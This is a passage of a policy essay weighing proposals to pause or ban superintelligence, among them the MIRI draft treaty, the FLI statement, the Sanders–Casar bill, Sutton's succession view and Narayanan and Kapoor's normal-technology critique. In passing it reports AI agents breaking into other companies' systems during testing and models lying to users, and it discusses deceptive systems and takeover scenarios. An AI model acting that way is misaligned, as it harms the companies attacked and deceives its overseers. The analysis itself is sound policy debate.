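The agreement would limit research to keep its limits on training effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about four years developers could do with 10²² FLOP what now takes 10²⁴. Sixteen hidden chips could then do in a week what would now take them two years. The agreement would prohibit or control research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites and on more efficient AI chips.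 It would allow research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and chips. They think an uncontrolled race would be more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of a few people. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. This comparison is weaker for research on algorithms, which sometimes takes only a few people and ordinary computers.

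The agreement would have no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect it might have to last for decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have years of demonstrated success and agree on which methods work, and once there are strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence carefully. The agreement is therefore meant as a moratorium, with the safe development of superintelligence as its final stage. But the draft articles do not include these conditions. Amendments would require consensus on the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in force after the other thought it had served its purpose.

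### Provisions that depend on irreparable takeover

The draft goes beyond the treaties it copies because Scher and colleagues fear a takeover that could not be undone. They say that superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", so their agreement would pressure countries that never joined. Members could respond to prohibited work with sanctions, then with sabotage or the seizure of chips, and as a last resort with military strikes. A country that left would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues could not readily find a precedent for these withdrawal terms.

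The claim that failure would be irreversible also explains why the draft's 10²⁴ limit on training compute is below what it took to train several models already in use. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training, and they want a wide margin of safety. If failures were recoverable, a regulator could instead raise the limit in steps and lower it again after the first serious accident.

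The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the developer wanted only a better translation program.

Other provisions would be useful in a much more modest agreement. Inspections, chip registers and whistleblower protections would help rivals check each other's compliance with a two-year pause or a treaty on AI cyberweapons.

The draft also lets people continue to run existing models, because Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that those models could not do much to advance superintelligence. That may no longer be true. If models in use today can do a substantial share of AI research, the agreement would have to restrict their use as well to be consistent with its premise. Scher and colleagues say that such controls would be more invasive.

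### Tools, agents and other reasons for a halt

Scher and colleagues distinguish capable tools from systems that "don't remain passive tools." Their distinction combines the question of whether a system acts on its own with the question of whether people can recover from the harm it does.

Whether an AI acts on its own is a separate question from whether the harm it does is permanent. An AI agent that deletes a company's files acts on its own, but the company can switch it off and restore a backup. An obedient system could do permanent harm. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence might establish authoritarian rule that nobody could undo. Whether the harm is permanent matters more for deciding how severe a halt should be.

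As Scher and colleagues say, people who do not fear takeover may support a halt for other reasons. But most of these reasons would support a different measure from the one in their draft:

| Reason | A halt it could support | Mismatch with the MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A halt on any model that helps people make them | The agreement encourages drug-discovery research, which people could misuse |
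| Cyberattacks | A pause on release while defenders repair vital systems | The reason weakens as the repairs progress |
| Mass unemployment | A pause while governments prepare | Employers could continue to automate jobs with existing models |
| War between major powers | Mutual limits on military AI | Strikes on data centres could start a war |
| Concentration of power | A halt until public institutions can control the technology | The United States and China would hold vetoes over the whole system |

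These five reasons are stronger together because no single fix would address them all. A government that worried about all five might accept a long pause on larger models. Scher and colleagues also argue that advanced AI will almost certainly produce at least one catastrophic technology that nobody can defend against well. If so, one careless country could endanger the rest, and a worldwide halt would make sense even if every AI system obeyed its owner.

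This is the best case for a halt of similar scope that does not rely on the fear of takeover. But it depends on a forecast about technologies that do not yet exist, and Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive such disasters. A survivable disaster is a good reason for strict controls, but a much weaker one for bombing a data centre to prevent a single training run. Permanent authoritarian rule could justify more because it could not be corrected afterwards, which is also the concern that drives the original argument.

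Under the removal test, the answer to (a) is yes, because several ordinary dangers could justify some halt. On (b), only an irreparable harm could justify the full agreement. Its drafters rely on takeover as that harm, although they also describe others.

### Richard Sutton's welcome for a successor

Someone can expect AI to succeed humanity and still oppose a ban. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks people should welcome this future. The newsletter Import AI (2023) reported his call to accept "AI succession" in the same year as the pause letter.

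Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he thinks succession to AI or to humans augmented by AI is inevitable, according to Patel's transcript, *Richard Sutton*. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world; researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works; they will not stop at human-level intelligence; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

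The last step is close to the claim that superintelligence could disempower humans, but Sutton draws a different conclusion because he values the outcome differently. In his history of the universe, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now creating intelligence by design. He says we could be horrified by these new beings or decide that "they are our offspring and we should be proud of them". In the abstract for his talk *The future of AI*, he also rejects centralised control based on fear or safety, a position that would rule out an agreement like MIRI's.

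Inevitability alone is a poor objection to a moratorium, just as the certainty of death is no reason to refuse medicine. Scher and colleagues also expect people to build superintelligence one day, but want to decide when and how. An agreement between the United States and China would weaken the first step of Sutton's argument, at least while it lasted.

Sutton's claim that succession would be good is more important, because it challenges the premise that no benefit could justify the risk. Patel objected that calling future beings our offspring does not make them safe. Nazis were human, he said, and we would still worry about handing power to a generation of them. Sutton replied that humanity's own record is poor and that most people have little influence over the future anyway. His points are reasons to be open to change, but they do not show that a particular AI system would do better.

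Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. A takeover by a misaligned system would violate that condition more than any moratorium would. He expects designers to understand the intelligence they create, whereas Yudkowsky and Miotti fear systems that their developers do not understand. Someone could therefore share Sutton's hopes for a distant successor and still want to stop companies from building one with today's methods. Sutton might not accept this position, because he opposes central control.

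People who fear superintelligence can also disagree about the remedy. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit group that published a bleak forecast about AI in 2025, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay it until 2040 to give the world time to prepare. Yudkowsky estimates that the safety research would take at least 30 years, which, counted from 2023, would make 2040 more than a decade too soon.

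## The case for a ban until safety is shown and the public agrees

The arguments of Yudkowsky, Miotti and the MIRI agreement depend on persuading people that superintelligence could lead to an irreversible takeover. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, depends on a weaker claim. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Someone with no idea how likely a takeover is could sign this, because the uncertainty is itself a reason to wait. The Sanders and Casar bill has a similar aim, but its ban on superintelligence is permanent.

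### The Statement on Superintelligence

The signatories call for a "prohibition", but they describe a moratorium, because its length would depend on scientific agreement and public support. Governments could lift it only once they had both, and even then they would not have to. The signatories do not say who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how much public support would be enough.

The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the institute's concerns: economic displacement and disempowerment, loss of freedom, dignity and human control, threats to national security, and possible human extinction. Several of these could come from systems that do exactly what their owners want. For example, an obedient system could do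 office work more cheaply than any clerk, or help a government read every citizen's messages.

The institute contrasts superintelligence with "controllable AI tools" for specific problems in fields such as health, energy and education. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the statement, wants people to develop powerful tools quickly but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines". This contrast combines how broad a system's abilities are, how well it performs and whether people can control it, which do not always go together. A chess program beats every human player, but it can do only one thing and anyone can switch it off. A general-purpose chatbot isn't a tool for one specific problem, and it isn't superintelligence unless it outperforms everyone at most tasks. The statement barely covers such systems. Companies could keep training larger general-purpose models, and the signatories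 don't specify when that training would have to stop.

More than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed the statement when The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported its launch. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex also signed.

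Supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence, like the signatories of the 2023 pause letter, gave very different reasons. Prince Harry wants AI to "serve humanity, not replace it", which is close to the successor premise. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the US National Security Council, wants developers to know before releasing a superintelligence that it cannot escape human control. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that imitates humans, "groom[s] our kids" and earns fortunes from advertising. His complaint is largely about products already on sale, which the prohibition would not remove.

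### Russell's reading

Russell points out that AI developers themselves see a serious risk that their technology will wipe out humanity, and he regards the statement as a demand for adequate precautions. He says it is not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". On his reading, the signatories want to put the burden of proof on developers, as drug regulators do with new medicines.

This fairly describes the demand for scientific consensus, which doesn't depend on any theory about what AI is. But the statement is stricter than an ordinary safety requirement, which a company can meet with evidence about its own product. No company can produce a scientific consensus, and a group of respected dissenters could delay one for years. The signatories would also make developers wait for public support, even after scientists had agreed that the technology was safe.

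The moratorium might never end if scientists had to agree that AI met the standard Bengio sets. He wants researchers to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or malicious use. Hardly any useful technology meets that standard, and even a kitchen knife fails it. The moratorium could end if scientists only had to agree that the chance of a catastrophe was extremely low.

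The prohibition would also make it harder for scientists to get evidence of safety. Engineers usually find out whether a machine is safe by building and testing it, which nobody could do with superintelligence during the prohibition. Scientists could study weaker systems, but if Scher and colleagues are right about alignment, those may not reveal the hardest problems. Governments might then need to allow some closely supervised development before scientists could agree.

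### Public consent and the poll

People can demand a say over AI without having a view on what it is or whether it might one day replace humanity. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres in the US midterm elections of November 2026, and passed about 33 restrictive ones. The voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and the strain on infrastructure.

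Still, companies launch most products, including smartphones, without asking the public, so defenders of the statement need to explain why superintelligence is different. Their best explanation is that people can refuse to buy a phone but cannot opt out of a catastrophe or of an economy in which nobody will pay for their work. This argument rests on how large and unavoidable the effects would be, and it would apply equally to a dam that flooded a valley. Someone who expects AI to replace humanity has an extra reason to ask humanity first, but the demand for consent doesn't depend on that expectation.

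Public support is a poor test of safety, because people might welcome a dangerous system for its benefits or reject a safe one. The signatories guard against a popular but unsafe system by also requiring scientific consensus. But a safe system that could cure many diseases would remain illegal as long as the public disliked it. People who want a democratic choice about humanity's future may accept this, but it is harder to accept for someone who, like Russell, defends the prohibition simply as a safety requirement.

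The institute published a US poll alongside the statement. In it, 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll also found that 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development.

Hardin reports these results without giving the question wording or sample size. The wording matters because many respondents had probably never thought about superintelligence, and a question that mentions safety encourages a cautious answer. The institute was also campaigning for the policy the poll supported.

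The institute's leaders claimed more than these figures show. Max Tegmark, its president, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not support the status quo, which could include people with no opinion. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their work was acceptable but that the institute had, though it had asked only Americans. The 64 per cent figure is evidence that many Americans want scientists to agree first. It doesn't show whether they would then support superintelligence, as the statement's demand for public support requires.

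### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced his version of the bill in the Senate as S. 5493, and Casar introduced his in the House as H.R. 10538. The bill combines several measures, which differ in what they cover and how long they would last:

| Measure | What it covers | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its full staff and has set safety rules |
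| Federal approval | Advanced AI systems, before their developers release them | Indefinite, once the pause ends |
| Ban on dangerous abilities | Systems that can, for example, help design nuclear or biological weapons | Indefinite, but the department would supervise the removal of such abilities |
| Ban on superintelligence | Systems that exceed humans in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent |

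Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Their summary of 3 September included systems that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that wrote, translated and programmed as well as an average office worker might have counted. By 23 September the definition required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to their announcement in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It is still unclear whether the system must outperform the average person or, as in the institute's definition, everyone.

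A clear legal definition of superintelligence has become more important because the US president uses the term for AI in general, which would include email spam filters. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that Donald Trump had told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents.

The ban on dangerous abilities could affect companies much sooner than the ban on superintelligence. The bill's "superintelligence precursor characteristics" include an AI's capacity to deceive humans or modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar says the bill also bans "AI building AI", or recursive self-improvement. In Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, he promises "no one is coming to take away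 your ChatGPT". But some models already lie to their users, so whether that promise holds depends on how strictly officials interpret deception.

The pause's 10²⁵ threshold is based only on the amount of computation used to train a model. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach it after processing about 17 trillion word fragments in training. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, so officials could respond as developers learn to do more with the same amount of computation.

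According to The Standard, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause, or deploy any they had not yet released. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves, and developers use it to correct faults. If a model on sale gave users instructions for a cyberattack, its developer could keep selling it but could not retrain it to refuse. In a product recall, by contrast, the maker has to repair the fault or stop selling the product. Sanders and Casar could avoid this problem by adding an exception for safety repairs.

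Politicians as well as engineers would determine when the pause ended. A president who wanted it to last could leave posts in the department empty, and one who opposed it could quickly fill them with officials who would write weak rules.

After the pause, companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter. They would have to submit plans before starting development and give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, alter it or disable it.

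People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that we should not be playing such games. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

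Both versions were still in committee in November 2026. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants it at the top of their agenda. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in 2027. Trump could veto it if it passed. He has said he wants to encourage superintelligence, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for new models.

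A bill in the United Kingdom also seeks to ban superintelligent AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both countries' bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control (the loss-of-control premise). A British law would matter most to Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, while OpenAI and Anthropic could keep working in the United States.

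### Removing the successor from the pause

The pause easily passes part (a) of the removal test, because Sanders and Casar have reasons for some kind of halt that do not involve a successor. They point to AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that broke into other companies' computers, and they warn that AI could help people make biological weapons. Sanders fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. In a press release from Sanders's office, Casar complains that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

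These reasons do not automatically justify a pause of this scope and length. Its sponsors also need to show that milder measures would come too late or do too little. Governments often let an industry continue while they set up a new regulator, and other members of Congress have responded to similar dangers with milder bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk.

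The sponsors argue that companies have failed to restrain themselves. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or delay development if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and the sponsors claim that none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. That claim was too strong when they made it on 3 September 2026, because OpenAI had slowed its work in August. But a company can end a voluntary slowdown whenever it likes, which is a good reason to prefer one required by law.

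The sponsors can also defend the pause's breadth because, until the department exists, the government will not have enough staff to inspect each large model. This justification would end when the department was ready, as would the pause. So if the escapes are serious enough to make waiting dangerous, the pause also passes part (b), except for its restriction on repairs.

### Removing the successor from the permanent ban

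The permanent ban covers systems that could destroy or disempower humanity, as well as systems that could do neither but outperform humans in most domains.

The ban on destructive systems does not depend on the premise that AI is a successor to humanity. Casar fears superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", and misuse by humans alone would justify the ban. No government would willingly let a private company own a machine that could overthrow it, even if the machine obeyed every order. Nuclear weapons are also tools, and the sponsors compare the prison terms they propose with those for developing such weapons unlawfully.

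A permanent ban on every system that exceeds human performance is much harder to justify. Suppose engineers showed, through decades of work on gradually stronger systems, that they could build one that people could always switch off and nobody could use to cause a catastrophe. The approval rules in the same bill would then seem sufficient. Some people might still oppose the system because it would take their jobs or make its owners too powerful, but Congress could also respond to those problems with taxes or public ownership.

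The ban's defenders could argue for keeping it despite such evidence because it is bad in itself for machines to surpass humans, which comes close to the successor premise. Or they could argue that no evidence of safety could ever be good enough. Casar's comparison to a food truck does not help them, since an inspector who closes a dirty truck lets it reopen once it is clean.

Sanders and Casar could reply that a later Congress can repeal even a permanent ban. But repeal would depend on who held power, and the ban would not require Congress to reconsider when the evidence changes. Even supporters of the ban may want a shorter one. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks the current path will most likely end in existential catastrophe, welcomes a ban "for the foreseeable future".

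The institute's statement does better on this part of the test because its signatories would allow superintelligence under certain conditions. If Sanders and Casar adopted the condition about scientific consensus, they could defend their whole ban without assuming that AI is a successor to humanity, as long as scientists did not know how to make such systems safe.

### Whether the definition assumes a successor

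Someone who rejects the successor framing might object that a ban on superintelligence relies on that framing. Laws usually define dangerous products by their effects, such as how poisonous a chemical is or how much energy an explosive releases, but the institute defines superintelligence by comparing it with people, as if the two were competitors. According to this objection, AI overtaking humans matters only if the most intelligent beings end up in charge, which Ralston's comparison with chimpanzees is meant to show.

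The best reply is that human ability appears in the definition because people are part of the safety system. They read the code, check the calculations, notice when something looks wrong and decide when to switch a machine off. If an AI system wrote control software for a power grid that no programmer could follow, engineers could not find a dangerous fault by reading it, even if the AI had no goals of its own. Human ability limits what is safe here, much as the strength of the steel limits the pressure in a boiler, and recognizing that limit does not require seeing AI as a rival to humans.

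This is a good reason to be more careful as AI approaches human ability, but it does not make human ability a sharp boundary. The engineers could test the software on a simulated grid, and mathematicians already use simple programs to check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. The institute's definition of superintelligence mentions only performance, although the actor Stephen Fry, who signed the statement, says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power we could neither understand nor control. People's ability to control such a system would depend on how well they could check its work by other means, and on whether they could stop it before it did serious harm.

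The boiler comparison also suggests that the limit should rise as supervision improves, just as stronger steel allows higher pressure. Defenders of a permanent ban cannot accept this, but the signatories of the statement can, because they set conditions for lifting the prohibition.

People who think superintelligence is impossible might regard a ban on it as harmless, like a ban on perpetual-motion machines. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when the statement appeared, considered large language models overrated and expected them to reach a technological dead end. But sceptics would find the Sanders and Casar bill harder to dismiss, because its pause and its rules on dangerous abilities would apply to models that companies can already build, even if no one ever builds superintelligence.

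## The normal-technology case against general halts

Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton University, have opposed general halts since the 2023 pause letter. They accept that AI can do serious harm and that governments should regulate it. But they think the harm arises mainly when people deploy it, and that halting its development could leave society less safe.

### The reply to the pause letter

Narayanan and Kapoor answered the Future of Life Institute's open letter in March 2023 with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, safety and the effect on jobs were three of the main risks of AI, but thought the institute had chosen a speculative version of each. The letter warned of machines flooding the internet with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that propaganda is easy to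 write but hard to spread, and worried more about people trusting a chatbot's mistakes. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice, and later found errors in 41 of them.

On jobs, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without paying them, and to workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT. A pause on the next model would help neither group. On safety, they noted that hackers could already trick AI assistants into revealing personal data.

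They said the institute had a "containment mindset" taken from nuclear weapons and human cloning. They thought it suited AI poorly, because language models are far cheaper to build and many people know how. They also expected new risks to come mainly from the thousands of applications that companies were connecting to models, so they recommended product safety and consumer protection measures tailored to each application. A search engine that invents a source needs a different remedy from a medical assistant that suggests the wrong dose, and a limit on training compute would not fix either problem.

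The reply is convincing about harms from products already on sale, but it was only partly right about where new risks would arise. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. OpenAI was testing the agents internally, so consumer protection for search engines or medical assistants would not have prevented the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a test with internet access is a kind of use, but then regulators would need to supervise what AI companies do internally as well as what they sell.

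### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider view in "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They later wrote in their newsletter of the same name that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

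"AI as Normal Technology" mainly argues that a more capable model affects the world through a long series of steps. Developers improve their methods, companies build products, people learn to use them, and organisations slowly change how they work. Governments can intervene at any of these steps, so how fast models improve matters less than it seems.

On loss of control, "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. The paper accepts that capabilities will probably keep growing, but argues that a very capable system is dangerous only if it also has power, and that people can limit that power. For example, a bank could let an AI agent prepare payments while a simple separate program blocked any payment above $10,000. Engineers already use similar safeguards, such as giving a program access only to what it needs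 and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

The argument fails if a system can take power that nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely because the people in charge will also have AI to help them. They predict, for instance, that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If that prediction is wrong, an AI agent might talk a bank employee into removing the limit.

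### Catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", and explain the term by contrasting two examples. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on a collision course or not, so the 2 per cent reflected only what the astronomers did not yet know, and further measurements settled the matter. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent, more observation is unlikely to settle the question, because the answer depends largely on events that have not happened yet.

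A risk is speculative, in their sense, if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the question. The word doesn't mean "imaginary" or even "unlikely". In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about".

The main example in "AI as Normal Technology" is the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that seizes the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. The paper argues that this story depends on doubtful assumptions about how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it before they ever gave it a factory.

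A deceptive system might behave well in early trials and cause harm only once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimates of the risk, such as the 10 per cent chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable. They say that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events, like the millions of past accidents a car insurer can use, nor an exact model, like the one a poker player can use to calculate the odds. This, they say, is why the forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more.

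If misalignment is a speculative risk, governments should fund research to resolve the uncertainty, but that leaves open whether they should let developers continue in the meantime. A government could delay a training run while researchers studied the risk, whereas astronomers can't delay an asteroid while they measure its path. If the delay did no harm, the uncertainty would be a good reason for it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need to show that restrictions on AI would themselves do harm.

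### How protection against superintelligence could do harm

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers face a dilemma because protecting against one kind of AI risk can make another worse. If superintelligence is the danger, it helps to have only a few developers, whom governments can watch closely. If AI is a normal technology, the main danger is that people will use it to dominate or exploit others, which is easier when only a few people control it.

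"AI as Normal Technology" argues against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain a powerful capability. It argues that governments probably could not enforce such policies, and that the policies would create single points of failure. In the 2000s, worms spread quickly through computers that ran Microsoft Windows because so many machines shared the same flaws. Similarly, if thousands of hospitals and companies relied on one licensed AI model, a flaw in it could expose them all. Fewer outside researchers would also be able to study how the most advanced models work.

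They admit that the dilemma affects their own proposals. They want developers to publish more open-weight models, but concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

How far this objection applies depends on the halt's design. Licensing can protect established companies, because small competitors may not be able to afford a licence. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would stop the largest companies from training advanced models, as well as smaller ones, although they could still profit from models already on sale. The MIRI agreement would concentrate power in governments, since the United States and China would both hold vetoes. The six-month pause of 2023 would probably have been too short to concentrate much power in either companies or governments.

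### Restricting freedom on disputed premises

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some halts would be illegitimate. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say policymakers should look for measures that people with very different values can accept, and that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

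Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2024 dispute over an AI safety bill in California. Some opponents were companies protecting their own interests, but others were scholars and advocates of technological progress. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of these scholars and advocates thought the government was exceeding its authority, because its reasons would convince only people who already shared the bill's unstated premises.

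This principle is similar to the removal test. Many reasonable people reject the premise that AI is a successor to humanity, so under this principle a halt that depends on the premise would be illegitimate. A halt that makes sense without the premise is easier to defend. For instance, a developer that suspends its tests after its agents attack another company is responding to an event that Narayanan and Kapoor also take seriously.

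Some people who fear AI far more than proponents of the normal-technology view do accept part of this argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that regulation can coerce people who doubt the risks, "and there is some chance they are right!" He concludes that rules should impose no more burden than necessary, though he firmly believes that governments will need to act.

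The principle has a weakness, because AI companies also act on a controversial belief, that they can control what they build. If they are wrong, other people will suffer. A family living beside a proposed chemical plant can reasonably reject the owner's assurances, and few people would say the family must prove the danger before the state can intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that everyone knows chemical plants sometimes explode, whereas nobody has seen an AI takeover. This is a good reply to a halt justified only by the risk of takeover, but a much weaker one to a halt justified by AI cyberattacks, which have already happened.

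### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published another essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute in reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had suggested that the dangers of AI justify "extraordinary" regulation. Thompson had not defined the word, so they offered a definition of their own. They treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree, which depends on three marks:

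- **The measure is precautionary.** It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, without evidence that the harm has occurred. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive measure could deal with the risk.
- **It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.** If a government stops a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it, the company and its honest users pay for what the criminals might do.
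- **It bypasses normal governance.** A president might act by emergency declaration or executive order, for example, and avoid the democratic process that usually controls restrictions on liberty.

A measure can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more of them it has, the stronger its justification must be. Kapoor and Narayanan don't apply them to recalls, drug approval or a ban on superintelligence, but their definitions give a different result for each:

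| Measure | Precautionary? | Burdens people who are not responsible? | Bypasses normal governance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of a faulty product | Usually only a little, because someone has found a defect | Little, because the maker pays for its own fault | No, if an agency acts under existing law |
| Drug approval | Yes, because every new drug stays off the market until its maker provides evidence | Partly, because makers of safe drugs and their patients also have to wait | No |
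| Statutory ban on superintelligence | Very much so, because no such system has yet caused harm | It depends on the harm | No, because legislators debate it and vote |

Drug approval is strongly precautionary, yet most people regard it as an ordinary part of government. A more precautionary measure needs more justification, but it may have enough. Drug approval has a strong justification, because some new drugs do serious harm and trials can often identify them. A permanent ban on superintelligence is more precautionary, because no evidence of safety would end it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* falls between the two, because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition.

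The ban would burden the wrong people if legislators fear that a terrorist will use superintelligence to design a virus, because it would restrict developers for someone else's crime. But if they fear that developers will lose control of their own systems, the ban restricts the people who would be responsible. By September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were themselves arguing that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

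A statutory ban does well on the remaining criterion. In November 2026, Ansari again called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). These measures are extreme, but they would go through a normal process. A much smaller measure can do worse, as when the US government used export controls against Anthropic's model Claude Fable in June 2026. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who wants AI development to pause, thought the government had acted for bad reasons and "like a clown show", but welcomed the precedent (*Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*). Kapoor and Narayanan worry about this kind of precedent because officials who can stop one model for bad reasons can stop others the same way.

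### Where restrictions would end, and the alternative

Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary measures where they would stop. Would they restrict open-weight models, require approval for every new model, or prevent researchers from moving between countries? If supporters cannot name a limit, Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to demand more power for the government each time AI improves.

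Proponents of the normal-technology view give two historical examples. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later removed these restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

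These cases show that a government can easily restrict too much when most uses of a technology are harmless, and that legislators and courts can correct the mistake. Thompson was vague about what he wanted, so the demand for a clear limit is a fair criticism of him. Sanders and Casar's bill partly meets that demand with a compute threshold and a list of dangerous abilities, although officials could change the threshold every year.

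Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Their best example comes from computer security, where fuzzers and similar tools have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones make it fail. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, but defenders often gained more from them because they had better access to their own software and could fix the flaws they found.

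For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest closer checks on orders of synthetic DNA and better tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would also help against a terrorist who had never used AI.

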